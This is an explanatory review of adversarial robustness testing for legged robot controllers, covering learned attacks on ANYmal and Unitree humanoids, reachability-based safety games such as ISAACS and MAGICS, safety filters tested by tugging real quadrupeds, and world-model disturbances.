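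A limit on how fast a disturbance can change can also exclude disturbances that do occur. A parcel dropped onto a robot adds its weight at once, and friction falls abruptly when a foot moves from carpet to ice. A designer could allow wind to change only slowly but let the payload's weight change suddenly once or twice per episode, so that both disturbances would behave much as they do in reality.

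## Learned attacks on the ANYmal walking robot within realistic limits

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (ETH Zurich, May 2024) attacks learned controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, by searching for sequences of small disturbances that would make it fall. Unlike the work of Liang and colleagues, it bases its limits on the attacks on experience with robots in the field.

One target was a simple blind controller, with no map of the terrain, that the team used for many of its comparisons. The other was a far more capable controller that had rarely failed in the field and had been used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments. Each controller stayed fixed while the adversary trained with PPO, as in the work of Gleave and colleagues.

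### Limits from field experience

The team points out that toppling a 50-kilogram robot with a 10,000-newton push gives no useful information about its controller. It chose attacks based on three common sources of trouble: sensor errors, outside forces and hazardous operator commands. For sensor errors, it ignored the joint angles, which modern encoders measure almost exactly, and concentrated on the robot's estimate of its own orientation, which depends on a noisy inertial sensor. It used small forces on the feet to represent stumbles and slips.

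The table gives the limits for attacks on the capable controller. The adversary acts every 0.02 seconds, and each disturbance may change by at most a tenth of its maximum per step.

| Disturbance | Maximum | Change per step | Change per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | 0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 2.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | 0.5 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s | 2.5 rad/s |
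| Error in roll, pitch or yaw | 3° | 0.3° | 15° |
| Force on the feet | 15 N | 1.5 N | 75 N |

Going from one limit to the opposite one takes 20 steps, or 0.4 seconds. The largest force is about 3% of the weight of a 50-kilogram robot.

The limit on orientation errors has the best support. The team compared ANYmal's estimates with motion-capture measurements while the robot walked on flat indoor ground, and the errors peaked at almost 3°. Errors grow on uneven or slippery ground and when something pushes the robot. The other limits, including those on the rate of change, rest on the team's judgement.

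### Rewarding the adversary for falls

RARL's zero-sum reward is poorly suited to walking robots, because much of their reward depends on details such as matching the commanded speed, lifting the feet and keeping torques low. Suppose a controller earns −0.2 per step while the robot staggers under attack, and 0 after it falls. A zero-sum adversary then gains 0.2 for every step the robot stays up, so it earns more by keeping the robot staggering than by making it fall.

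The Zurich team's adversary instead maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r^{\text{aux}}_t\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}$ is 1 at every step until the robot fails. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a robot that never fails costs the adversary 100 points in total. Toppling it after 69 steps, about 1.4 seconds, halves the cost.

The first fall may take a long time to find, so auxiliary rewards guide the search:

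$$r^{\text{aux}}_t = c_1\, g_z + c_2\,(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\Big(0,\; \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}} - 1\Big)$$

The term $g_z$ is −1 when the robot is upright, and it increases as the robot tips over. The $\omega$ terms measure how fast the body rolls and pitches, and the last term counts joint torques $\tau_j$ above their soft limits. The team removed parts of this reward to test whether the adversary needed them.

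| Adversary's reward | Iterations to converge | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the controller's reward | 320 | No |
| No penalty for survival | 280 | No |
| No reward for tilting or shaking | 650 | Yes |
| No reward for excess torque | 720 | Yes |

The adversary probably failed without the survival penalty because it could earn rewards for shaking and torque only while the robot stayed up. Changing the reward weights also produced other kinds of failure. With a large weight on torque, the adversary learned to overload a knee motor, and with no auxiliary rewards it made the robot's body hit a front leg.

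### Smooth disturbances from small weights

An adversary trained only to make the robot fall still tends towards bang-bang disturbances, which keep flipping between positive and negative extremes. The estimator errors that the team recorded do not behave this way, so the team added a penalty on the adversary network's weights.

Each layer of such a network multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights $W_i$. The norm $\lVert W_i \rVert_\infty$ is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a change in its inputs. The functions between layers magnify nothing, so for any two states $s$ and $s'$ the adversary $\mu$ satisfies

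$$\lVert \mu(s) - \mu(s') \rVert_\infty \;\le\; \Big(\prod_i \lVert W_i \rVert_\infty\Big)\, \lVert s - s' \rVert_\infty$$

The product is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit change in input. The team subtracts this product, weighted by $\lambda$, from the adversary's objective as a penalty. If the product is 3 and the disturbance ranges from −1 to 1, a full reversal needs some input to change by at least two thirds, whereas a bang-bang adversary can reverse after an arbitrarily small change. In simulation, adversaries trained with the penalty still made a controller fail, as did those trained without it.

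The penalty makes the disturbance a smooth function of the state, but not necessarily of time. When a foot hits the ground, the joint speeds jump, and the disturbance may jump with them. The limit of a tenth per step prevents this on the capable controller. Under both measures, the adversary can still observe everything the controller observes.

### Four push tests and a hundred volunteers

The team first compared the learned adversary with standard push tests on the simple blind controller. The robot walked forward at 0.4 metres per second in simulation, and every method could push its body with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. The four standard tests were a constant random push, a random push that changed every two seconds, a full-strength push in a random direction that changed every two seconds, and a single push lasting 0.2 seconds. None caused a failure in 1,000 trials,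 whereas the learned adversary caused one every time.

No failures in 1,000 random trials suggests a true failure rate below about 0.3%. Random pushes therefore rarely topple this robot, although the adversary can topple it with a push within the same limits. The difference is when each push arrives. *Reduced-Order Model Guided Contact-Implicit Model Predictive Control for Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) notes a similar effect in a simulated humanoid, where the same push can be easier or harder to survive depending on when in the gait it arrives.

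The adversary could also change its push 50 times a second, far more often than any of the tests. A second experiment shows that it had other advantages too. The team invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to try to topple the robot while it ran the same controller. They used joysticks to set the push and change the commanded sideways speed and turning rate. After learning the controls, each volunteer had five minutes to try. For a fairer comparison, the team trained an adversary that could not observe the joints and could change its output only five times a second.

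Three volunteers succeeded, taking an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds to make the robot fall. The adversary took an average of 1.38 seconds and also made the robot roll faster as it fell. The adversary had far more than five minutes of practice, so the contest is weak evidence of what a determined person could learn to do. This restricted adversary comes closer than the others to passing the test on information, since a human opponent could observe roughly what it observes. It can act only five times a second, but it still responds without a reaction delay.

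The team trained a similar controller under random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. This controller withstood stronger attacks than one trained without random forces, but an adversary with the same 100-newton limit could still topple it.

### Three degrees on the real robot

The capable controller was harder to defeat. Within the limits in the table, no adversary succeeded with commands, orientation errors or foot forces alone, but combining any two was enough. The team considers this realistic because well-developed controllers usually fail through a combination of causes.

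In the hardware test, the adversary used only commands and orientation errors, because the team could not accurately reproduce the adversary's forces on a real robot. With orientation errors of up to 3°, ANYmal lost its balance on flat ground in both simulation and reality, with similar joint movements. The team stopped the real trials before the robot hit the ground. With errors of at most 2°, the robot stayed up in both settings.

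The agreement shows that the simulator predicted the real robot's response to these inputs. But the 2° result comes from scaling down an attack designed for 3°. An adversary trained from the start with a 2° limit might have found a different sequence that worked, so the result does not show that 2° of error is safe.

In simulation, the adversary also used the terrain. Near stairs, it turned the robot towards the edge before toppling it, but on flat ground it attacked without turning the robot first. The method also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 whose controller had no neural network. That controller used model predictive control, which plans each movement by optimising over a physical model.

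### Could the estimator make these errors?

This attack passes more tests of physical realisability than most earlier attacks. Estimators do make errors of nearly 3°, operators do change commands within half a second, and the rate limit prevents instant reversals. The separate limits on roll and pitch are slightly loose, since maximum errors in both give a total tilt error of about 4.2°.

The team injected the errors digitally, by altering the orientation that the controller received. The hardware trials therefore show what happens if the estimator makes this sequence of errors, but not whether it ever would. The adversary also chose each error to suit the robot's posture and combined it with a badly timed command, whereas an operator who changes the command does not know the estimator's error at that moment.

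The team calls the risk of meeting such failures in operation "non-negligible". This is supported by the fact that a slipping foot can unbalance the robot and corrupt its orientation estimate at the same time, which makes a large estimator error at a bad moment more likely than chance alone would suggest. But the team measured the size of real errors, not how often they follow a harmful pattern. An engineer could estimate that by replaying many hours of recorded errors in simulation and counting the falls.

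The Zurich team did not report how its attacks on ANYmal lined up with the gait, and its full adversary used joint measurements that video would not supply. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, therefore goes beyond the evidence when it takes the study as proof that attackers can systematically exploit weak phases of the gait and suggests that they could recognise those phases on video.

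### Fine-tuning, and what a failed attack proves

The team then trained an adversary with all three kinds of disturbance and used it to fine-tune the capable controller. The robot faced this adversary in 5% of cases and the usual random disturbances in the rest. A higher share risks making the controller too cautious.

New adversaries, trained against the fine-tuned controller with orientation limits from 0.1° to 5°, all failed in simulation and on the real robot. An operator also disturbed the robot during the real trials. The fine-tuned robot kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost it. The team reports no failure counts for these demonstrations, and no controller given the same extra training with only random disturbances, so part of the improvement may come from longer training.

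Any loss of performance was small, as the average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second on every terrain. By comparison, *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), a review, notes that domain randomisation makes a controller more resilient but reduces its performance, because the controller learns an average solution that suits no particular robot exactly.

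As with any learned adversary, a successful attack may exist even where the new attacks fail. In two cases, the team's adversaries with the wrong reward failed where those with the full reward succeeded. The adversaries also tend to settle on a single strategy in each training run.

In another experiment, the team trained a blind controller with pushes only from roughly ahead and behind, which left it weak against sideways pushes. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to the left. After fine-tuning, the controller resisted leftward pushes better, but a second adversary showed that it was still weak against pushes to the right. Retesting with only the first adversary would have missed that remaining weakness. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* presents its method as a first step towards verification and states that the method is not guaranteed to find every weakness.

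### The smallest successful attack

A successful attack also gives a number. Let $\varepsilon$ be the limit on the disturbance. The smallest limit at which controller $\pi$ can fail is

$$\varepsilon^{*}(\pi) = \min\{\varepsilon : \text{some adversary with limit } \varepsilon \text{ makes } \pi \text{ fail}\}$$

This measure is easier to interpret than a reward-based score because it is in newtons or degrees. An engineer can compare it directly with the forces or sensor errors the robot will encounter.

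To estimate the smallest force that makes a controller fail, the team gave the adversary its current force limit as an input and varied that limit during training. They then lowered the limit until the controller withstood the attack. This is better than scaling down the forces of a finished attack, because the adversary has trained at each strength. The team tested three controllers similar to blind-walking ones, but with terrain data as an added input. The one trained without random pushes failed at the smallest forces, the one trained with them withstood larger forces, and the one fine-tuned against an adversary withstood the largest.

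The estimate is an upper bound on the true value. Comparing two controllers is fair only if the search was equally thorough for both. If the search finds a failure at 40 newtons for one controller and at 60 for another, the second may be sturdier, or its weakness may be harder to find.

Most robot studies do not report the smallest successful attack. *ADP* (2026), a method for training humanoids, reports the strength of push that the robot survives in 80% of trials, measured with sudden speed changes of 1.5 to 4.5 metres per second from four directions. A robot could do well on this measure and still fall after a much weaker push at the wrong moment. For accidental knocks, which do not depend on the robot's joints, the 80% figure is closer to what an owner will experience. The smallest successful attack matters more when the opponent is hostile or when even a rare fall would be serious.

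### Choosing when to attack a humanoid

Humanoids are harder to balance than four-legged robots, and researchers have since trained learned adversaries against them. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, worked with the Unitree G1. Their adversary alters the controller's observations and actions, and it aims at falls, as on ANYmal. They argue that constant attacks make a controller overcautious, so their adversary also decides at each step whether to act:

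$$\max\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\Big] - \lambda \sum_t b_t$$

Here $R$ is the adversary's reward for harming the robot, and $b_t$ is 1 if the adversary acts at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The penalty $\lambda$ for acting is the same whatever the size of the disturbance, so the adversary acts mainly when the robot is vulnerable. For example, a few attacks around the transition from flat ground to stairs were enough to make the robot fall. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the trained controllers, but raising it further made attacks too rare to be useful.

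The published version, *Keep on Going*, compares controllers under random and learned disturbances with the same limits. Controllers trained with domain randomisation completed 94.4% of runs under the random disturbances and none under the learned ones. Those trained against the selective adversary completed 97.4% under the random disturbances and 95.7% under the learned ones. The 95.7% figure is weaker evidence of robustness if the test used the same adversary as the training.

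On the real G1, the researchers tested ordinary difficult ground instead of the attack, with 50 trials per terrain.

| Terrain | Domain randomisation: success | Selective adversary: success |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 54% | 90% |
| Stairs | 47% | 84% |
| Gravel | 71% | 93% |
| Sand | 73% | 90% |
| Grass | 82% | 95% |

The average rises from 65% to 90%, the relative improvement of about 40% that the paper reports. This matters more for practical use than resistance to the attack, because slopes and gravel did not come from the adversary. The disturbances are less realistic than those on ANYmal in one respect, because switching $b_t$ on or off can make an error appear or vanish within a single step, which resembles a brief sensor glitch more than gradual estimator drift.

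### Arms, ropes and measured forces

Other humanoid projects base the adversary on a physical source of disturbance. *Adversarial Locomotion and Motion Imitation for Humanoid Policy Learning* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the robot's upper body as the adversary of its legs. Swinging arms disturb a walking robot, and the motors limit how hard and fast they can swing. But when the researchers let an upper-body adversary learn freely, it ended episodes early or struck the legs, so they replaced it with recorded human movements.

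The program ranks these recordings by how long a basic walking controller survives them. Training starts with the easiest recordings and reduced movements. It moves to harder recordings when the robot lasts at least 80% of the maximum time on average, and otherwise goes back to easier ones. The resulting controller ran on a full-size Unitree H1-2.

The recordings do not respond to the legs, so they pass the test on information, and anyone can watch them to understand the disturbance. However, they are no longer a worst case. Shi and colleagues prove that training both halves against each other approaches an equilibrium, but their proof is for an upper body that learns to do harm and does not apply to one that replays recordings.

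For a robot hanging from a rope, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *HAFO*, compute the pull from a spring and a damper:

$$f = K_p\,(x_{\text{des}} - x) + K_d\,(\dot{x}_{\text{des}} - \dot{x})$$

where $x$ is the position of the robot's pelvis, $x_{\text{des}}$ the position that the rope pulls it towards, and $K_p$ and $K_d$ the stiffness and damping. This force depends on the robot's state for a physical reason, so its use of that information is realistic. The formula is still only an approximation of a rope, because it would push the robot back if the pelvis passed the target, while a real rope would go slack.

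Limits could also be based on measured disturbances. *ADAPT* (Lyu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the disturbances on a G1 without force sensors. It compares the robot's momentum with the value predicted from the robot's model and motor commands, and attributes the difference to a disturbance. In tests with known torques on the arms and waist, the estimates followed the true values in simulation and on the real robot.

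Lyu and colleagues feed the estimate to the controller to help it resist pushes. A designer could also record the estimate over weeks of use and base an adversary's size and rate limits on the records. The estimate includes both outside forces and modelling errors, such as unmodelled friction, which is useful because force adversaries are meant to represent both. However, a filter removes fast changes from the estimate, so limits based on it would be too low for sharp blows.

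### Adversaries written as programs

An adversary can learn from its failures without using a neural network. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote attacks on a simulated G1 and defences against them. After each of eight rounds, both sides received the results and the opponent's code, then revised their own programs. Because the attacks are readable code, an engineer can trace every disturbance to a rule, which is seldom possible with a trained network.

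The contest repeated a pattern seen with ANYmal. One defence rejected large false tilt readings, but a false tilt that grew gradually still made the robot fall. A stricter filter then let the robot finish its walk in two of three trials. Later attacks targeted other inputs and the defences themselves. The robot reached its goal in 11 of the 90 trials that paired a defence with an attack able to stop an undefended robot.

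These attackers could send false data through the robot's software, so their disturbances are realistic only if an intruder has entered the robot's network. The experiment covers one series of eight rounds on a three-metre walk over flat ground. It gives no evidence that the defences would work against a new attacker. Benaharon and colleagues recommend testing each new defence against all earlier attacks as well as the latest one.

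## Learned safety games tested by pulling on real robots

The attacks on ANYmal could show that a controller was unsafe but not that it was safe. Exact reachability analysis can show both, but only for systems with up to about six state variables, and the models of four-legged robots in this section have 36. Researchers, most of them at Princeton University, have therefore trained neural networks to approximate the safety game. *ISAACS* (Hsu, Nguyen and Fisac, 2022) began with a simulated car. Later versions ran on real four-legged robots, and the researchers recorded the force as people tugged the robots from different angles.

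The networks serve as a safety filter, a program that checks each action an ordinary controller proposes and overrides any that could lead to an unavoidable failure. The ordinary controller then only has to perform its task.

### Scoring a run by its worst moment

In a safety game, the score is not a sum of rewards but the smallest safety margin at any moment of the run. The margin $g(x)$ might be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and it is negative once the robot has failed. If a car passes three obstacles at distances of 20, 3 and 15 centimetres, its score is 3. The value function gives the score when both sides play their best:

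$$V(x) = \min\Big\{g(x),\; \max_u \min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}$$

High values are good for the controller, as in rFVI. Wherever $V$ is zero or more, the controller can stay safe indefinitely against every disturbance in the disturbance set. The adversary chooses $d$ after the controller chooses $u$, so it can respond to each action.

ISAACS approximates this solution with three networks. The critic estimates $Q(x,u,d)$, the smallest margin to expect after action $u$ and disturbance $d$. The controller learns to raise this estimate and the adversary learns to lower it. After each simulated step, training moves the critic's estimate towards

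$$y = (1-\gamma)\,g' + \gamma \min\{g',\, Q(x',u',d')\}$$

where $g'$ is the margin in the next state $x'$, and $u'$ and $d'$ are the two networks' next moves. Suppose the next margin is 0.3 and the critic expects it to fall to 0.1 later. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the target is $0.03 + 0.09 = 0.12$, as if each step had a one in ten chance of being the last. Training raises $\gamma$ towards 1 to approach the true score of 0.1.

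### Why the adversary learns faster

The controller should prepare for the adversary's best response, but during training it faces whatever the adversary has learned so far. A small example shows what can go wrong. Let the controller have one adjustable number $\theta$ and the adversary one number $\psi$, with the score

$$J(\theta,\psi) = \theta^2 + 2\theta\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\psi^2$$

The adversary's best response is $\psi = -2\theta$, which leaves the controller with $-\theta^2$, so the controller should choose $\theta = 0$. But while $\psi$ stays at 0, the score is $\theta^2$, and the controller gains by moving away from 0. If both players follow their gradients with the same small step size, they spiral away from the solution. They converge to it if the adversary's step size is more than twice the controller's.

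ISAACS updates the adversary several times for each controller update. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the adversary a higher learning rate. Both follow the reasoning behind the remedy that Zhang, Hu and Başar proved for linear systems, in which the adversary reaches its best response before each small change to the controller.

MAGICS also corrects the critic's training. When the critic's estimates change, the controller and the adversary change their behaviour in response. The correction uses second derivatives to account for this response, which an ordinary update leaves out. With soft actor-critic (SAC), each corrected update takes about 10.5 times as much computation as an ordinary one. The researchers adopted an approximation that reduces this to 1.8 times.

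They tested the two changes separately on simulated tasks, using SAC and another standard algorithm, advantage actor-critic (A2C). The table shows how each controller did against the adversary MAGICS trained. Higher numbers are better.

| Task and algorithm | Equal learning rates | Faster adversary | Faster adversary, corrected critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, A2C: games won | 59.6% | 36.4% | 78.8% |
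| Pendulum, SAC: games won | 61.3% | 51.5% | 66.5% |
| HalfCheetah, A2C: reward | 361 ± 155 | 316 ± 282 | 972 ± 289 |
| HalfCheetah, SAC: reward | 990 ± 343 | 1218 ± 52 | 1444 ± 143 |

The full method did best every time, but the faster adversary alone helped in only one of the four comparisons. The theory explains why a slow adversary can ruin training, but it does not guarantee that a fast one will produce a better controller.

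A controller can also learn to beat only the latest adversary. To prevent this, ISAACS keeps a leaderboard of past controllers and adversaries. It draws the controller's opponent for each episode from the board, favouring adversaries with more wins. Periodically, it adds the current controller and adversary to the board, plays every controller against every adversary, and removes the worst performer on each side if the board is full. GRAD's growing populations serve the same purpose.

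### Overriding an unsafe action

The simplest filter hands control to the learned safety controller when the critic's value for a proposed action falls below a threshold. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) instead simulates a match from the robot's current state. The simulator applies the proposed action, then runs the safety controller against the trained adversary. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling, the filter allows the action.

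The requirement to reach a stable stance mattered on the real robot. A safety controller trained only to avoid falling overreacted and flipped the robot over almost at once.

Simulated matches are also easier to interpret than the number a critic outputs. An engineer who records them can see which simulated push led to each override, but not why the adversary's network produced that push.

### Tugs on two quadrupeds

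Nguyen and colleagues trained networks for two robots, the Ghost Robotics Spirit S40 and the Unitree Go2, against an adversary that pushed the torso with up to 50 newtons. People then tugged the real robots while the robots walked towards a goal. The last two columns compare the peak force in each run.

| Robot and controller | Runs without a fall | Highest peak in a successful run | Lowest peak in a failed run |
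|---|---|---|---|
| S40, simulated matches | 7 of 10 | 70.5 N | 52.7 N |
| S40, critic only | 4 of 10 | 80.9 N | 40.0 N |
| S40, no filter | 0 of 10 | – | 41.4 N |
| Go2, simulated matches | 8 of 10 | 215 N | 104.4 N |
| Go2, manufacturer's controller | 7 of 10 | 134.7 N | 94.3 N |
| Go2, no filter | 0 of 10 | – | 15.3 N |

When the filter used simulated matches, neither robot fell in any run whose tugs stayed within the 50 newtons used in training. The filters clearly helped the researchers' own walking controller, but the finer comparisons are uncertain. If the two S40 filters were equally good, a gap as large as 7 to 4 would arise by chance more than a third of the time. On the Go2, the manufacturer's controller did nearly as well with no such filter.

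The S40 results on irregular terrain are better evidence that simulating matches helps. The adversary did not include uneven ground, yet the robot completed all ten runs with the filter that simulates matches, compared with five with the critic-only filter and five with no filter.

Wang and colleagues repeated the tugging test with MAGICS on a Go2. They trained MAGICS and an ISAACS baseline for 1.5 million steps each, again with forces of at most 50 newtons, and used a filter based on the critic's value. The robot trained with MAGICS withstood pulls from different angles for the whole 25-second test, with peaks above 120 newtons. The ISAACS baseline failed under a pull that peaked below 120 newtons.

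Wang and colleagues do not state how many trials they ran, and the person pulled the two robots differently. In the earlier trials, a Go2 with a different filter and networks from an extended version of ISAACS survived a 215-newton tug. The test therefore shows that a controller trained with MAGICS can resist strong pulls, but it is weak evidence that MAGICS is better than ISAACS.

### What a person's pull verifies

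A person's tug on the torso passes the tests on cause and size because someone actually pulled that hard. It also passes the tests on rate and combination because a human arm produced the whole force. The real robot has motor lag, friction and sensor noise, which a simulated adversary can only approximate. The hardware tests on ANYmal, by contrast, did not include the adversary's forces.

But a person pulling on the robot is far from the worst case, because they react late and cannot feel the joint speeds. They can also only pull the robot towards themselves, while the adversary in training can push it in any direction.

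The robot's response also affects the force. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the largest pull that each S40 controller could withstand, one controller walked with the pull, and ten attempts failed to produce a larger force. A fixed standing pose, with no learning, withstood at least 140 newtons in every direction tested. The adversarially trained controller withstood 100 to 150 newtons, and a similar controller trained with domain randomisation withstood 43 to 72. The last comparison favours adversarial training, but the fixed pose shows that a high peak force can come simply from standing firm, which doesn't help a robot that has to walk.

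A learned adversary in simulation may find harmful pushes that human testers miss. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the adversary could push a simulated Go2 with up to 50 newtons, in any direction and at any point on the torso. With a filter based on learned values, the robot stayed safe in only 38% of 50 trials. The test counted a low torso as a failure even if the robot did not fall, and the controller was not the one that Wang and colleagues had tested. Even so, the result suggests that a well-aimed push of 50 newtons can do more harm than a push of 120 newtons from a person.

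### Correcting actions earlier

Oh and colleagues attribute part of that poor result to how the filter intervenes. It does nothing until the predicted value reaches zero, then gives full control to the safety controller. By then, a small error in the critic can cause a failure. The robot also switches back and forth between the two controllers and makes little progress.

Their alternative uses a control barrier function, a function that is zero or more in safe states and that the controller must not lower too quickly. They prove that the exact value function $V$ is a valid barrier function and covers every state from which the controller can guarantee safety. At each step, the filter chooses the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies

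$$\min_d Q(x,u,d) \;\ge\; \beta\big(V(x)\big)$$

where $\beta(r)$ is never more than $r$. Suppose $\beta(r) = 0.9r$ and the current value is 0.5. The action must then leave a value of at least 0.45 under the worst disturbance. The permitted drop shrinks as the robot approaches danger, so the filter makes small corrections early.

Searching for the worst disturbance at every step would take too long, so another network supplies it. The adversary trained against the safety controller may not be the most harmful against other actions. Oh and colleagues therefore trained a second adversary against many controllers saved from several training runs and let it observe each proposed action before responding.

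This filter was tested only in simulation, where the Go2 stayed safe in all 50 trials, compared with 38% for the switching filter and 16% with no filter. However, the test used the same adversary network that the new filter uses for its predictions, so the filter could anticipate every push. A new adversary trained against the finished filter would be a harder test. Even against the adversary used here, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%, because there were only 50 trials.

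### Jumping a gap and facing an opponent

A filter that only prevents falls can keep a robot safe by stopping it from doing its job. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Winning a Won Game*, studied a Go2 that has to jump a 25-centimetre gap. They first learned a value function for staying safe on the far side, then another for reaching a state from which the robot can stay safe there. The adversary pushed the robot's torso with up to 30 newtons of force. The table shows the results of 1,000 simulated episodes per filter.

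| Filter's goal | No failure | Reached the far side | Landed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Avoid failure and reach the far side | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Also stay safe after landing | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The real robot also jumped the gap and landed safely, but the researchers don't report how many attempts it made or how often it succeeded. They applied the adversary's forces only in simulation.

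In *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the disturbance comes from an opponent. Two simulated Go2s start at opposite ends of a field 5.2 metres long, and each tries to reach the other's line. A robot loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The adversary acts by moving its own body, as in the games of Gleave and colleagues, so there is no stated limit in newtons. The method, S2C, uses MAGICS to train a safety filter against an opponent that tries to make the robot fail. It then trains the playing controllers with the filter in place.

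In simulation, S2C won 76.5% of its games and avoided safety violations in 90%. Adding the filter to other methods' trained controllers raised their safe rates by up to 22.4 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. Those controllers had been trained without a filter, and the filter kept having to override their actions.

Against S2C, the strongest available opponent won 11 percentage points more games than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 points against the other methods. But all of these opponents had been trained to play the game in general, and none had been trained specifically to beat S2C. Gleave and colleagues exposed their runner's weakness by training an opponent specifically against it.

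In the hardware version, a robot played a human for ten rounds in each role. As attacker, the robot reached the line in seven rounds and avoided violations in eight. As defender, it held the human off until time ran out in seven and avoided violations in nine. The best alternative method succeeded in five rounds as attacker and six as defender, but the trials are too few to rank the methods. The human was a realistic adversary who could watch the robot and feint. An external system tracked both players, which is help the robot would lack elsewhere.

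### What local convergence does and does not ensure

Wang and colleagues prove that MAGICS converges to a local minimax solution under certain conditions. At such a solution, no small change to the adversary's network would do more harm, and no small change to the controller would improve its score once the adversary had responded. The networks settle there instead of circling forever if training starts close enough to the solution, the critic learns more slowly than the controller, and the adversary's learning rate is high enough. A companion result shows that other points where the gradients vanish are unstable, so training tends to move away from them.

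The theorem gives no method for finding a starting point that is close enough. The required learning rate depends on the solution, which nobody knows in advance. The proof also assumes the full critic correction, while the SAC experiments used an approximation that needs less computation.

The result's main limitation is that it is only local. An adversary that always pushes a robot to the right may be a local optimum, because slightly different pushes to the right do less harm, even if a push to the left would topple the robot. The published results contain a milder example. On the pendulum with A2C, the MAGICS controller won 78.8% of games against its own adversary but only 67.4% against one trained without the critic correction, so the simpler method had found a more harmful adversary.

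### Formal and statistical checks

The simulated car in the ISAACS study has only five state variables, so Hsu and colleagues could compare the networks with a grid solution of 91 million values. The critic had a false-safe rate of only 1.4%. The learned adversary was less reliable. It did not make the controller fail from 12% of the states where the computed worst disturbance did. A filter that relied on simulations against this adversary would wrongly treat those states as safe.

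Hsu and colleagues draw a useful distinction here. If the learned controller is poor, the filter only becomes more cautious, because it assumes a weaker rescue than is possible. If the learned adversary is poor, the filter becomes overconfident. They therefore keep the learned controller but replace the adversary with the set of all allowed disturbances:

1. Simulate the proposed action followed by the safety controller, with no disturbance.
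2. Compute a feedback rule that steers the car back towards this path.
3. Calculate every deviation from the path that the disturbances could cause.
4. Allow the action only if the car would avoid failure throughout that range.

In one dimension, suppose that at each step the feedback removes 20% of any deviation and then the disturbance adds at most 0.1 metres. The largest possible deviation is 0.1 metres after one step, 0.18 after two and 0.244 after three, and it never exceeds 0.5. If the planned path stays more than half a metre from every obstacle, no sequence of disturbances can cause a collision, including sequences that no adversary network has found.

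Hsu and colleagues prove that a filter of this kind keeps the car safe at least until the end of the period it has checked. They tested it from 395 starting states against the computed worst disturbance. When it checked five seconds ahead, it prevented every failure, compared with 99% for the filter based on simulated matches and 94% for one that used the sign of the critic's value. It also intervened more often than the filter based on simulated matches.

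The proof requires equations for the car's motion and a bound on the error from approximating them as linear. In the experiment, Hsu and colleagues allowed for that error by enlarging the disturbance limits by 5%, so the guarantee holds only if 5% was enough. The approach is much harder to apply to a walking robot, whose speed changes abruptly when a foot hits the ground, and the filters that people tested by tugging on quadrupeds have no such proof.

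Statistical checks need only a simulator. Both barrier-function papers suggest conformal prediction, which uses sampled runs to set a safety threshold with a known probability of error. A simpler check illustrates the principle. An engineer draws $N$ random starting states from those the critic rates as safe and simulates a run from each. If a share $\varepsilon$ of such states leads to failure, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $N = 688$, this is about 0.1%. After 688 runs without a failure, the engineer can therefore be 99.9% confident that fewer than 1% of those states lead to failure.

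This result applies only to the disturbances in the simulated runs. If a learned adversary generates them, the check would count any failure the adversary misses as a success, including the car's 12% of missed failures. An engineer could also run the check with forces recorded from people's tugs. It would then give an upper bound on how often tugs of that kind make the simulated robot fall, which may be more useful for a robot that works among people who are not trying to topple it.

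## Disturbances calibrated from data in learned world models

The adversaries in earlier sections mostly act on named physical quantities, such as a force in newtons or a tilt error in degrees, and an engineer sets the limits, often by judgement. Disturbances and limits are hard to specify this way for a robot that has to slide a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same tilt may deliver the egg intact or flip it over, depending on the egg's mass and the oil beneath it, neither of which the robot measures. An engineer would also struggle to write equations for a soft, slippery egg. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, October 2026) takes both the disturbances and their limits from recorded data. Its method, latent-space uncertainty-calibrated in-distribution disturbance (LUCID), trains a robot against the worst outcomes that are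 plausible under a model learned from the robot's own camera images.

### Predicting in a compressed space

A world model is a set of networks that predict what a robot's sensors will record after each action. An encoder compresses the camera images into a latent state, a list of numbers (544 in the egg task). A dynamics model uses the latent state and the robot's action to predict a probability distribution over the next latent state. A decoder turns latent states back into images. Training on recorded runs reduces the difference between the dynamics model's prediction and the encoder's output for the image that actually came next.

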